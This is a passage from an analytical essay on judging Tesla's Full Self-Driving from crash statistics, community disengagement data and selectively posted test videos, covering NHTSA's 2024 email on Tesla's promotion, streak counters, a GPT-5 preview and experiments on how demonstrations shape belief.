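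The failures that matter most are rarer than one takeover every thousand miles. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a fully autonomous car would have to drive to show that it kills no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. The report uses the same reasoning as above with the exact formula, n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where n is the number of miles, R is the chance of getting through one mile without a death and C is the desired confidence. For 95% confidence, the car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, or roughly 100,000 of Moss's trips in a row. A fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

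Even this assumes a perfect record. A car as dangerous as the average human driver would occasionally kill someone, so its testers would have to estimate a rate. Kalra and Paddock show that estimating a rate to within a fraction δ requires (1.96/δ)² events. Getting within 20% requires 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A safer car would need even more miles for the same precision, because deaths would be rarer.

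Fleets are no longer so small. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its request for approval in Europe, reports that owners have driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD. But a person was supervising on all those miles, so any death rate calculated from them describes the car and the driver together and can't show what would happen if the driver stopped watching.

Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, and Kalra and Paddock thought that a few million miles without any could demonstrate an acceptable rate. Tesla's dossier contains a claim on about this scale. Tesla says its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, with no observed collision due to the system's performance. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such collisions is one every 264,000 miles. Kalra and Paddock give the American rate of reported crashes as 190 per 100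 million miles, or one every 526,000 miles, so an average driver would have about a 22% chance of covering Tesla's distance without one. When they include unreported crashes, they estimate 382 per 100 million miles, which lowers the chance to about 5%.

Whether 793,000 crash-free miles is better than an average human driver's record depends on which human crashes one counts. The Tesla miles were also driven on European roads with the company's own drivers ready to intervene, while the human figures come from American roads and drivers with no such backup. Tesla has far more data from its customers and reports much lower collision rates with FSD than without it. It acknowledges, however, that owners' choices about when to use the system may affect the comparison, for example if they switch it off in bad weather.

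### Counting takeovers instead of crashes

Crashes are rare, so enthusiasts count takeovers, which happen often enough for a few hundred people to learn something. Companies with permits to test autonomous vehicles in California report their takeovers to the state, and those vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV (2026). FSD in a customer's car is a Level 2 system, so it falls outside that scheme, and Tesla has not published its rate of takeovers. The best public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, a website where owners pool their records.

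Elias Martinez, a former US Marine and one of the earliest FSD testers, runs the tracker. According to *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025), drivers log problems on the car's screen as they happen and upload the records afterwards, and weekly recognition for the top contributors makes it a friendly competition. A Volkswagen executive has praised the tracker as a benchmark, and Musk has shared its charts.

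The FSD Community Tracker counts a disengagement when the driver has to steer, brake or press the accelerator because of something the car did. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, for instance because the driver avoided an accident, or the car was about to run a red light or was on the wrong side of the road. Disengagements for choosing the wrong lane or merging discourteously are non-critical. Tapping the accelerator lightly to hurry the car along is only an "intervention", but it is a disengagement if the driver presses hard to avoid being hit from behind after the car brakes for no reason.

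These definitions are sensible, and clearer than those most amateur testers use. The choice of definition greatly affects the result. In 2024 the testing firm AMCI found 13 miles between interventions. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving third-party testing shows ridiculous 13 miles between interventions* compared this with the tracker's figures for version 12.5.1, which were 31 miles between disengagements of any kind and 174 between critical ones. All three figures could be accurate for similar software.

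However a critical disengagement is defined, the log can't show what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. If the car approaches a red light a little fast and the driver brakes, the driver logs a critical disengagement, but the car may have been about to brake too. Another driver, looking at the scenery, doesn't notice the car pass too close to a cyclist and logs nothing. A nervous driver will make the software look worse than a relaxed one. If owners relax as they get used to FSD, the miles between takeovers will rise even if Tesla changes nothing. Developers can partly correct for this by analysing incidents afterwards to work out what the car would have done, as Kalra and Paddock point out, but the tracker's volunteers can't.

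Roth, a blogger who analysed the tracker's data in 2026, compares takeovers with crashes. Tesla reports one major crash per 5.3 million miles on FSD, and the tracker had one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, which makes about 2,700 critical disengagements for every major crash. This ratio can't show how many of the takeovers were necessary, because it counts only the crashes that happened despite the driver. It leaves out the crashes that drivers prevented, and there could have been five of them or two thousand.

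### What six events are worth

In October 2025, Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14 disappoints with hallucinations, brake stabbing, and speeding* reported 732 miles per critical disengagement for the new version, based on a little over 4,000 miles of tracker data. Electrek had expected 800 to 1,200 miles and called the result a disappointment.

The article doesn't give the number of disengagements behind the figure, but it was almost certainly six. Five would mean 3,660 miles of driving, which is too few, and six would mean 4,392.

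Six is a small number, and chance could easily have made it three or ten. For counts below 30, Kalra and Paddock recommend an exact interval, which is calculated like the limit for a clean run but has both a lower and an upper bound. There would be a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more events if the expected number over that distance were 2.2, and a 2.5% chance of seeing six or fewer if it were 13.1. Dividing 4,392 miles by 13.1 and by 2.2 gives a 95% interval from about 340 to 2,000 miles per critical disengagement.

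That interval contains everything Electrek had hoped for as well as the figure for the previous version, so the data could not show whether the new version was better. By contrast, Electrek's *Tesla self-driving videos don't do anything, give us the data* had reported 342 miles for version 13.2.9 on 40,000 miles of driving. That implies about 117 events and an interval of roughly 285 to 415 miles, which is tight enough to be useful. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they assume that events are independent, when one driver may report several from the same difficult junction on the way to work.

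Earlier versions had given reason to wait for more data, because their figures fell as miles accumulated. Electrek reported at the time that version 12.5 began at 331 miles per critical disengagement, based on only 1,591 miles of data, and some fans were already raving about it. The average across all its updates later settled at 183. Version 13 had also slipped, to 489 miles, when Electrek compared it with Tesla's promise of a five- or sixfold improvement. The improvement at that point was 2.7-fold.

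Another trap is the kind of road. When Musk praised the tracker's figures as showing exponential improvement, Martinez told Fortune (2025) that in the city alone the distance had only gone from 21 miles to 40. Much of the apparent leap came from highways, where Tesla had replaced the old hand-written driving rules partway through version 12.5. (Later data put the city figure for version 13.2 at 217 miles, so the 40 was an early figure too.)

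A takeover rate that combines city and highway miles can change when only the mix of miles does. Suppose FSD needs a critical takeover every 700 miles in the city and every 4,000 on the highway, which is the right order of magnitude for version 14. If 36% of the miles are in the city, the combined figure is about one takeover every 1,480 miles. At 42%, it is one every 1,340 miles with the same software. These percentages come from *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), which found that the non-highway share in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% to 42% in about a year.

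### The rise and fall of version 14

The figure did not stay at 732 miles. On 12 November 2025 the investor Gary Black posted that it had risen to nearly 4,000 miles for version 14, about ten times the figure for version 13 (Gary Black Tracker (2025)). It kept rising, then fell by more than four fifths when version 14.2 reached ordinary owners. Roth's analysis was an attempt to explain this apparent collapse.

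Roth extracted the data behind the tracker's public charts, including records for 387 individual testers, most of whom the website's own menu doesn't list. The main figures by version are these, with the percentages restricted to testers who had driven at least 50 miles:

| Version | Total miles per critical disengagement | City miles per critical disengagement | Drives with a critical disengagement | Drives with any disengagement |
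|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2 | 444 | 217 | 3.5% | 19.8% |
| 14.1 | 9,263 | 4,109 | 0.2% | 15.9% |
| 14.2 | 1,642 | 696 | 1.1% | 16.9% |
| 14.3 | 1,750 | 853 | 1.0% | 35.5% |

Roth describes the peak of about 9,300 miles as "city miles", but in the code for the charts that number is the total, and the city figure is 4,109. Black's post doesn't specify whether its figure of nearly 4,000 miles is for total or city miles. It is about nine times version 13.2's total figure but 18 times its city figure.

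Roth concludes that the collapse was an illusion, largely because the share of drives without a critical disengagement "barely moves", from 99.8% to 98.9%. This is an easy mistake to make with percentages close to 100. The share of drives with a critical disengagement rose from 0.2% to 1.1%, which is between five and six times as high. Miles per critical disengagement fell by a factor of 5.6. These changes closely match, as expected if the average drive stayed at about 18 miles. The fall in the tracker's data was therefore real and needs an explanation.

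Roth considered three explanations, and the most natural is that new drivers joined. Version 14.1 went to a small early-access group, while version 14.2 came with a free 30-day trial for about 1.5 million cars. New drivers might take over more readily or drive on harder roads. To test this, Roth left out everyone with less than 50 miles. No version's percentage changed by more than half a percentage point, so Roth concluded that the explanation was false for the fleet as a whole.

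The filter is too weak to exclude newcomers, because someone on a free trial could pass 50 miles in a couple of days and then count as experienced. A better test would follow only the early-access drivers from 14.1 to 14.2. Half a percentage point also matters here. For version 14.1, the filter lowers the share of drives with a critical disengagement from 0.6% to 0.2%, so including the occasional testers triples it. For version 14.2, the filter makes no difference. This is evidence that occasional testers didn't cause the fall, but it doesn't test whether more regular newcomers did.

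Roth found no support for another possibility, that the software got worse between version 13 and version 14. Roth compared each tester's drives on the two versions, which holds the driver constant. Only 17 testers had usable data on both. Their share of drives without a critical disengagement rose by 1.6 percentage points on average, and 12 of the 17 improved or held steady.

But these pairs compare version 13 with version 14 as a whole, and the fall happened within version 14. Version 14.2 could be much worse than 14.1 and still better than 13, and the 17 testers' results would look the same. Roth also treats a tester's record as missing if it contains no critical disengagements, so the 17 all had at least one on both versions. This excludes everyone who improved to zero, as Roth acknowledges, but it also excludes anyone who had none on version 13 and some on version 14, so it's hard to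 know which way the result is biased.

It is also somewhat unclear what the missing records mean. Roth reports that the median tester on version 14 had no critical disengagements on 100% of drives. A tester who has had one can't score 100%, so either Roth counted the missing records as perfect for this figure, or some testers with perfect records were in the data after all. Roth's finding that 76% of tester records on version 14 contain no critical disengagement also depends on what the missing records mean.

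Roth thinks the peak probably came from too few miles. This is plausible, since a rate based on six events is very uncertain. Roth says the wide confidence interval on version 14.1 confirms it, but the interval in Roth's code runs from 9,138 to 9,388 miles, which is the narrowest of the intervals in proportion to its figure. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, such precision would require about 21,000 critical disengagements and nearly 200 million miles of driving, so the interval doesn't measure the uncertainty in the rate.

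The early Electrek figure implied six critical disengagements in the first 4,400 miles of version 14. If those six stayed in the data, version 14.1 must have covered at least 55,000 miles to reach 9,263 miles per event, far more than "a handful of early-access drives" would produce. Six events in 55,000 miles would give an interval of roughly 4,300 to 25,000 miles per event, far above the 1,642 of version 14.2, so chance alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. Martinez may instead have reclassified some early events, or a filter may have removed them, but Roth's post doesn't settle this.

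I would attribute most of the difference between versions 14.1 and 14.2 in the table to who was driving. The early-access group were keen, practised and fond of long trips, and a few people like Moss could each supply thousands of miles without a failure. But the data don't rule out that version 14.2 was also somewhat worse than 14.1. Comparisons between versions that many people drove are more reliable. Versions 14.2 and 14.3 went three to four times as far between critical disengagements as version 13.2 did, both in city miles and in all miles. Roth puts the gain at five to eight times, which these figures don't support.

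In version 14.3, critical disengagements stayed rare, but the share of drives with any disengagement doubled to 35.5%. Roth traces this to one build, 14.3.2, in which Tesla had rewritten part of the software, and points to owners' complaints about sudden braking and bad navigation. Roth also mentions that the same build introduced a structured way to log the reasons for disengagements. If this led drivers to record takeovers they would previously have ignored, better record-keeping would explain some of the increase.

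### The latest figures

In June 2026, the tracker showed 1,950 miles per critical disengagement for version 14. Roth estimates that Waymo, the robotaxi company, was driving 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed its safety drivers. Assuming that 62% of tracker miles are in the city, Roth converts this to 48,000 total miles, about 25 times the tracker's figure. Roth projects from the trend that the gap might close around 2031.

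If the table above is right, the city share of miles for version 14.2 can't be 62%, because city disengagements alone would then push the total figure below 1,642. The share could be at most 42%, and only if nobody had a critical disengagement on a highway. Comparing city miles with city miles avoids the conversion and makes the gap 35-fold for version 14.3. Roth based the forecast date on a trend fitted to six points, and the forecast's 90% range spans about a factor of 100 by 2032.

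Roth's figures show no critical disengagements in some states, so the limit from the start of this section applies directly. Nevada had none in what appears to be 21,363 miles, and Roth treats this as a minimum for the true distance between critical disengagements. The 95% limit is a third of that, about 7,100 miles, which is still far better than the average for the whole tracker. Tennessee had none in 5,021 miles, which only shows that they are rarer there than one every 1,700 miles or so. The tracker's average is already better than that, so Tennessee may be no better than average.

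On 21 November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15, claiming a 25-fold drop in critical interventions. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) notes that Tesla gave no baseline. *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim* (Faisal, 2026) reports Electrek's estimate that this would mean about 50,000 miles between critical interventions, so the estimate presumably started from a figure near the tracker's 2,000.

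Owners could soon check part of Tesla's claim. About 5,850 miles without a critical disengagement, on a fair mixture of roads, would be enough to show that version 15 averages more miles between critical disengagements than version 14, which averaged 1,950. If Tesla's claim is true, a run of that length should have no critical disengagements almost nine times in ten. Confirming the claimed 50,000 miles would take 150,000 miles without one, nearly four times what the tracker had collected on version 13.2.9 when Electrek reported its figure. A single critical disengagement would increase the distance required.

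## Which tests get filmed, posted and promoted

Most people form their idea of FSD from clips rather than from the tracker's figures. A clip reaches them only if a driver filmed the trip, thought it worth posting, and used a platform that showed it to strangers. A driver who posts good trips somewhat more readily than bad ones can badly mislead viewers about the software without faking anything.

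### The arithmetic of posting

Suppose a share p of a tester's runs is clean, meaning that nothing went wrong. The tester posts each clean run with probability a and each failed run with probability b. The clean share of the posts is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

In a hypothetical example, 90 of every 100 drives are clean and 10 are failures. A fan who posts 20% of the clean drives and 5% of the failures publishes an average of 18 clean drives and 0.5 failures per 100 drives, so 97% of the fan's posts show clean drives. A critic with the same software who posts 2% of the clean drives and 50% of the failures publishes an average of 1.8 clean drives and 5 failures, so 26% of the critic's posts show clean drives.

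Among posts, the ratio of clean runs to failures is the true ratio, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a/b. If the true ratio is nine to one, the fan's selection multiplies it by four and the critic's divides it by 25. The amount a tester leaves out doesn't matter in itself. Rafael Santoni estimated that 90% or more of his testing time went unpublished, but this would be harmless if good and bad drives had the same chance of appearing.

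Viewers can't work out the true share of clean runs from a channel's posts unless they know a/b. A channel on which 97% of runs are clean could come from software that runs cleanly 97% of the time and a tester with no preference, or from software that runs cleanly 64% of the time and a tester who is twenty times as likely to post a success. Progress also barely shows on the fan's channel. If the true share of clean runs rose from 90% to 99%, failures would drop tenfold, but the clean share of the fan's posts would rise only from 97.3% to 99.7%.

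Watching posts from both fans and critics doesn't reliably correct the error. If the fan and the critic each make a hundred drives, 78% of their combined posts show clean drives. Returning to 90% would take about three such fans for every critic, and nothing keeps fans and critics in that ratio.

### What testers stand to gain or lose

Nobody has published a and b for real testers, but the non-disclosure agreement that the first FSD testers signed suggests which way they leaned. Vice confirmed its wording with several of them. It prohibited them from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides, and reminded them that many people wanted Tesla to fail. It also encouraged them to post "responsibly and selectively" and to consider sharing fewer videos. The wording Vice quoted doesn't tell anyone to hide failures, but a tester who has just read that critics will misuse the footage could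 infer that videos of failures are the ones to leave out.

Galileo Russell initially wanted to show "not only the good stuff" and kept all five attempts in the monorail video, including the one in which the car turned toward pedestrians. When Taylor Ogan's clip of that moment spread, Russell asked Ogan to delete it, complained about the lack of credit and threatened to contact Ogan's employer. Twitter later removed the clip. In the next video, Russell expressed regret for leaving the moment in and said Tesla didn't want testers to share everything because people take clips out of context. Russell had to interrupt these remarks because the car had mistaken a bus-stop bay for a lane and was trying to drive over the curb. Russell left that footage in, so even a tester who had decided to be selective still posted some failures.

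Critics who share a fan's video of a failure may see fewer such videos from that fan afterwards. This mattered in 2021, when critics depended on fans for most of their footage. Two of the testers who refused to talk to Vice said they mainly wanted to avoid making Tesla look bad. Another tester, who spoke anonymously, worried that someone might see one very bad video, take it for the latest software and never look at the technology again. That worry is fair for old clips, but an old clip of a success can also mislead people once Tesla has changed the software.

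Testers' rewards depend to different degrees on what they post. Early access probably gave Tesla the most influence, because Tesla could withdraw it. A referral link pays only when a viewer uses it, so it also favours good drives. Advertising income depends on views, and a near miss may attract more than a quiet commute. Share ownership is harder to assess, but profit can't explain much because one video will hardly move the share price of a company as large as Tesla. Vice noticed that testers typically put their investments and beta access first in their social media profiles, which suggests both mattered more as signs of belonging.

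A critic's audience comes for failures, so a critic gains little by posting an uneventful drive. In 2022 the Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's FSD, published a video of a test using a child-sized dummy on a closed course. Fortune (2022) reported that the video had roughly a million views by late August. Tesla's lawyers demanded its removal and wrote that the test misrepresented the technology. Some Tesla fans, many of them shareholders, tried to disprove the result by repeating the test with real children, until YouTube's moderators intervened. One successful stop would have given the fans a clip to counter the Dawn Project's, but only very weak evidence that the car reliably stops for children.

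### What gets watched

Platforms filter posts a second time when they decide which ones to show. If a clean run gets v views on average and a failure gets w, the ratio of clean runs to failures among views is the ratio among posts multiplied by v/w. If a failure drew twenty times as many views as a clean run, the fan's 36 clean posts for every failure would become 1.8 views of clean runs for every view of a failure.

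The factor of twenty is invented, and the real one can't be estimated from view counts, because they depend on both the platform's ranking and the size of the account's following. But a drive without a mistake can become hugely popular if something else about it is shocking. VOA's *Dangerously Trending* described a 2021 TikTok clip of three young men dancing in their seats, beers nearby, as a Tesla drove along a highway at 105 km/h with nobody behind the wheel. The clip got nearly 2 million likes and 105,000 shares.

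That was a clean run if judged only by the car's driving. Most of the clips of sleeping and gaming drivers that Lambert describes as a genre made for the algorithm also show clean runs. An attentive owner's trip to work is a clean run too, and a far more common one, but people have little reason to share it. Among successful drives, the ones that spread furthest may well be those with the worst supervision, a distortion that a formula with only two outcomes doesn't capture.

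### How Tesla affects the tests

Tesla influenced a and b by choosing the first testers and asking them to be selective. It may also have influenced p. Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers* (2024) relays a *Business Insider* investigation that drew on more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one of them anonymous. Several data annotators, who review clips from customers' cars to help train the driving software, said they had instructions to focus on Musk and a select set of "VIP" drivers. Three workers described a system that prioritized data from drivers likely to share their experience online. Electrek adds that Tesla was already known to send its own test cars along routes from popular videos.

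Some of the workers offered a reasonable engineering explanation: content creators push the software to its limits and so produce useful training data. The effect on viewers would be the same whatever the reason. If the extra work made 97% of runs clean on an influencer's usual streets while other owners got 90%, the influencer could post every run and still give the same impression as the fan who hid failures. Posting every run corrects for selective posting but not for this difference in performance, which the influencer might not know about.

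The workers' accounts don't establish how large the difference was. Fred Lambert, Electrek's editor, had found FSD noticeably worse in Quebec and the American Northeast than in influencers' videos, which came mainly from California. He had suspected that Tesla trained mostly on west-coast roads, which would produce such a gap without any favouritism. Either way, Lambert had reason to object when Musk told people to judge FSD by these videos.

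Tesla also chooses which owners' tests to promote. After David Moss's drive across the country, Tesla invited him to its Texas factory to make a video about it, according to Tesla North's *How to Drive 2,700 Miles Across the US* (2026), and put the video on its website. A company has good reason to feature Moss's trip but not Justin Demaree's crash. In the formula, b is then close to zero, and when b is zero, the clean share of posts is 100% for any software that ever succeeds. A company's collection of successes therefore gives no evidence of how often the system fails, though it is good evidence that each success happened.

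Companies have less control over what invited guests post. Several people at Tesla's 2025 Robotaxi launch posted the cars' mistakes (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *U.S. regulators are circling after Tesla’s Robotaxi launch included unexpected behavior*). Whoever posts a video judges whether the run was clean, so failures can get even into a company's own footage if nobody there recognises them. In June 2026 Tesla published a video to celebrate FSD's approval in Denmark. The newspaper *Politiken* examined it and found the car using a bus lane and a bicycle path, ignoring a no-entry sign and turning right where a sign forbade it, according to Electrek's *Tesla promotes FSD misuse in its own videos* (2026).

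### The NHTSA email of May 2024

When Tesla reposts an owner's clip, the clip gains a much larger audience and appears to have official approval. NHTSA raised this with Tesla in spring 2024, when the company was offering a free trial of FSD and had just changed its label from "Beta" to "Supervised". The agency asked for a briefing, which Tesla gave on 15 April. Tesla pointed out that it tells drivers in the owner's manual, on the car's display and in a YouTube video that the car is not autonomous and that they must remain vigilant and in full control.

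At that meeting NHTSA's staff raised a post that Tesla had shared four days earlier, about a man who used FSD to get to hospital during a heart attack. Tesla continued to repost owners' stories. On 14 May, after a further discussion, Gregory Magno, who led one of the agency's vehicle-defect divisions, emailed the company with seven examples:

| Tesla's post | What the owner showed or described | What Tesla added | Views |
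|---|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Driver with hands off the wheel as the car crosses a parking lot among pedestrians | The car was avoiding obstacles | 87,300 |
| 4 April | Hands-free U-turn at a dead end, which the driver likens to a robotaxi before taking the word back | The car waited for pedestrians and dogs | 76,600 |
| 11 April | 13-mile trip to an emergency room during a heart attack | FSD helped the owner get to hospital | 1.6 million |
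| 18 April | Account of how FSD could help ageing drivers who are losing confidence | FSD should eventually let anyone go anywhere | 830,000 |
| 26 April | Driver who wondered why the car had not moved on green, until someone sped past | The cameras and software never get distracted or tired | 16 million |
| 6 May | 50-minute drive from a parking garage after a sporting event | The price, $99 a month | 4.8 million |
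| 7 May | Driver sitting back and touching the controls only to answer the hands-on-wheel warning | FSD can help reduce fatigue | 50.3 million |

Magno wrote that these posts conflicted with what Tesla had told the agency. Commenters on the drive from the sporting event had predicted that more people who had been drinking would get home safely. Magno accepted that Tesla could communicate as it chose, but called the posts "lost opportunities to temper enthusiasm for a new product" with cautions about its use.

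The email also covered Tesla's website. A chat assistant there told visitors that FSD was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". A video on another page opened with the statement that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. Magno asked Tesla to revisit its communications so that they matched its own instructions and the system's actual capability, but the request carried no penalty.

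According to the view counts in the email, the seven posts had about 73.7 million views in total, nearly 350 times as many as the cautionary YouTube video, which had 212,500. The comparison is rough because the platforms count views differently, and X may count a user who scrolls past a post as a viewer. One post also accounted for two thirds of the total. But even the median post, about the heart attack, had more than seven times as many views as the video. The four posts that Tesla published after the briefing accounted for 98% of all the views.

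The two plainest demonstrations of driving, in the parking lot and at the dead end, had the fewest views. They were posted 18 seconds apart on 4 April, according to their identification numbers, which encode the time of posting (so Magno's date for the first seems to be a mistake). They were probably parts of one thread, and later posts in a thread usually reach fewer people, so the low view counts are weak evidence that viewers prefer a human story to a well-executed manoeuvre.

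NHTSA (2024) published the email that November as an attachment to a letter about four crashes, one of them fatal, that happened in glare, fog or dust while FSD was in use. BNN Bloomberg reported that Tesla did not respond to a request for comment.

Tesla still promotes very similar stories. Its *Customer Stories* include one from June 2026 about FSD in a medical emergency. A month later, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Helps a Customer Maintain Independence* (2026) described a 93-year-old woman who can now visit her son 400 miles away. Tesla states in a footnote to that story that the driver must remain attentive and ready to take over.

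Canada's advertising regulator has considered whether such a disclaimer is enough. Ad Standards' *Case Number #548* (2025) concerns a Tesla compilation of owners' clips, in which one man makes an espresso in the driver's seat and a woman dances with both hands in the air. The espresso scene carried an on-screen disclaimer that the driver must pay attention. A minority of the council thought the drivers seemed aware that they might have to take over, and that an advertisement for self-driving could reasonably emphasise that feature. The majority found that such behaviour compromised the drivers' ability to take over, and that the advertisement might encourage unsafe practices. Tesla did not respond. In May 2026 Tesla posted on X what appears to be the same espresso scene, with the words "Try it yourself" and a disclaimer, and Electrek counted 5.6 million views.

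### A score for not taking over

In May 2026 Tesla began giving owners their own version of Moss's record. The news site Tesla Oracle, in its article on FSD version 14.3.3, reported that the car's screen showed the distance driven on FSD since the last intervention, while an app displayed the owner's longest streak. The count resets when the driver takes the wheel, brakes, or accelerates to get out of danger. By June Tesla was also awarding on-screen badges, with digital confetti, for streaks of 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Now Celebrating Drivers Who Rack Up Big FSD Milestones* (2026).

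Chuck Cook, an experienced FSD tester, warned immediately that the counter rewards drivers for not disengaging when they might need to. A driver who brakes also loses more as the streak grows, from nothing at mile 12 to a badge at mile 4,990. Nearly everybody would still brake for a child in the road, so the counter is more likely to matter in doubtful cases, such as when the car approaches a red light slightly too fast.

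Cook was making a prediction, but Tesla owners had already driven badly to raise a score. In 2021 Tesla offered the FSD beta to owners with a good Safety Score, which it calculated from collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, close following and inattention. Vice reported that within 48 hours owners were tweeting about how they raised their scores, for example by driving round the block repeatedly or by not braking for cyclists. Access to the beta gave them a practical reason to do this. That reason has largely gone, but InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You* describes owners who still treat the score as a leaderboard.

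A streak also hides failures that the driver tolerates. To reach 20,000 miles, Moss put up with massive potholes and with the car getting turned around in parking lots, according to SlashGear. Potholes were a known weakness, since Tesla's notes for version 14.3.3 listed pothole avoidance among future improvements, but hitting one doesn't end a streak. In the formula, if 90% of runs are actually clean and drivers tolerate a third of the failures, about 93% of runs will look clean before anyone decides what to post, and the fan's channel would then show 98%.

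The same update asked drivers to select a reason after each takeover, which could make takeovers more informative. That helps Tesla's engineers more than the public unless Tesla publishes the answers. The Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried* reports that the update also gave drivers fewer alerts when they looked away from the road. Owners thus got a reward for not intervening and fewer reminders to watch for situations where they should intervene.

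### Early access to GPT-5

Chatbot developers also invite enthusiasts to test products before release. Willison (2025) describes previewing GPT-5 at OpenAI's headquarters a couple of weeks before the model came out. OpenAI invited five developers, who signed a non-disclosure agreement and a video release. They spent about two paid hours trying the model while a professional crew filmed them. Willison disclosed the payment and reported that most of his part in the video was about pelicans. Unlike FSD's testers, who chose their own clips, these developers were filmed by a crew that OpenAI supplied.

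Theo Browne, another of the five, makes YouTube videos about AI and praised GPT-5 highly. Many users disliked the model once they could try it, and some called Browne a shill. According to Birchtree's blog post *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, Browne replied that the released GPT-5 differed from the one in early testing. If so, even an honest and careful test could have misinformed viewers, because it was done on a different product.

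Birchtree suggested that taking part in the launch had also made Browne more enthusiastic, although Browne denied it. Its writer admitted feeling the same excitement when recording a podcast at a conference. A change in the model or flattery of the tester would each make the first review too favourable, so the review alone can't show which was responsible. A review by someone who had used the early model at home, unpaid and unfilmed, would have been a useful comparison.

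*Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026) reports, citing CNBC's sources, that the two companies have paid some creators between $400,000 and $600,000 for campaigns lasting several months. These campaigns usually show AI tools doing practical work. Some creators refuse, including one who could not support something they felt would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living. Such refusals skew the sample further, because the creators with the strongest objections to AI are the least likely to appear in paid demonstrations.

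## How watching a demonstration changes belief

A one-sided selection of clips misleads viewers only if the clips change their beliefs. Some viewers may discount what a fan posts, and others may have already made up their minds. Psychologists and engineers have run relevant experiments, though usually with something slightly different from a stranger's video of a car or a chatbot.

### Watching a person and watching a machine

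The clearest results concern human skills. Kardas and O'Brien (2018), in *Easier Seen Than Done*, asked 1,003 people online to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to pull a tablecloth from under a set of dishes on their first attempt. People who had watched a video of the trick once averaged 3.1, and those who had watched it 20 times averaged 3.9, a difference of half a standard deviation. Reading instructions for a minute instead of five seconds had no significant effect, and neither did extra time to think.

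Three further experiments compared such predictions with what people could actually do:

| Task | People | Predicted score after 1 viewing | Predicted score after 20 | Actual score after 1 viewing | Actual score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throwing a dart (0 to 100 points) | 193 | 34 | 44 | 27 | 21 |
| Doing the moonwalk (rated 1 to 10) | 100 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing a maze in mirror image (0 to 100%) | 270 | 56 | 68 | 48 | 49 |

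The extra viewings raised predictions by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations and made no significant difference to performance.

The illusion probably doesn't carry over directly to somebody watching FSD cross a junction, because these viewers misjudged themselves and that person is judging the car. When Kardas and O'Brien cropped the tablecloth video to hide the performer's movements, watching it 20 times no longer made people feel they had learned significantly more than watching it once. The illusion seems to depend on viewers being able to follow the steps, and a dashboard video doesn't show how the software makes decisions. The 20 viewings were also of the same clip, which gives no new information when repeated, whereas 20 different clean drives are at least some evidence about the car.

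The illusion may apply better to the driver's role in a Level 2 system. Taking over in time is a skill, and a viewer who watches Galileo Russell brake for the pedestrians might conclude that it is easy. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is true, the last of Kardas and O'Brien's experiments suggests that a little hands-on experience might help. Museum visitors watched a juggler 20 times and then held the bowling pins for a minute without juggling them. Their rating of how much they had learned fell from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Writing an explanation of the juggling, or reading the pins' size and weight, made no significant difference, so a written warning to stay alert may not help much either.

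Wald (2020) studied how people judge others rather than themselves. People who had watched a successful performance 20 times judged another person's failed attempt more harshly than people who had watched it once, and trying the task themselves made them less harsh. Watching repeated success can raise what viewers expect of other performers. This is closer to what a fan's channel might do, but Wald's performers were also human.

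### Videos, names and trust in automated cars

For cars, the best evidence that presentation can change behaviour comes from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), an experiment by Singer and Jenness with 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Everyone drove the same Cadillac, with its branding hidden. Half first learned about a system called "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised its capabilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised its limitations and the driver's responsibility. Within each half, a third read a booklet, a third watched a video and a third had an in-person demonstration. Both versions were accurate and included the important safety information.

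Virtually everyone in both groups understood that they had to watch the road. But the AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could detect and avoid vehicles beside it, although they had been told it could not. On a 31-mile highway drive, they kept their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals longer than the other group did. Keeping hands off the wheel isn't misuse in itself, since the Cadillac's system allows it. But the AutonoDrive group was also more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control, and a car going 60 miles an hour covers 440 feet in five seconds.

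Drivers tended to become more confident after driving the car, and many of the gaps between the groups persisted or widened. The name and the emphasis changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Still, an enthusiast who films twenty minutes of smooth driving and reminds viewers to pay attention gives them something much like the AutonoDrive material.

In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception*, Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues (2025) came closer to the enthusiasts' format by showing 70 people recordings of real automated drives. One drive had no errors. In the other, the car couldn't get through a construction zone and a remote support team gave it wrong guidance, among other problems. Beforehand, some participants watched a video about the dangers of automated vehicles, some watched one about their safety benefits, and the rest watched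 neither. These videos didn't significantly affect trust, but the car's performance did, partly through how confident, anxious or hostile the drive made people feel.

Avetisyan and colleagues infer that trust may depend more on experience than on prior beliefs. Their design favoured that result. Each participant saw both drives and could compare them, but the introductory videos divided the sample into three groups of about 23, which could easily be too small to reveal an effect of ordinary size. Participants also saw the car only on a screen, which is useful here because it means that recordings alone were enough to change stated trust.

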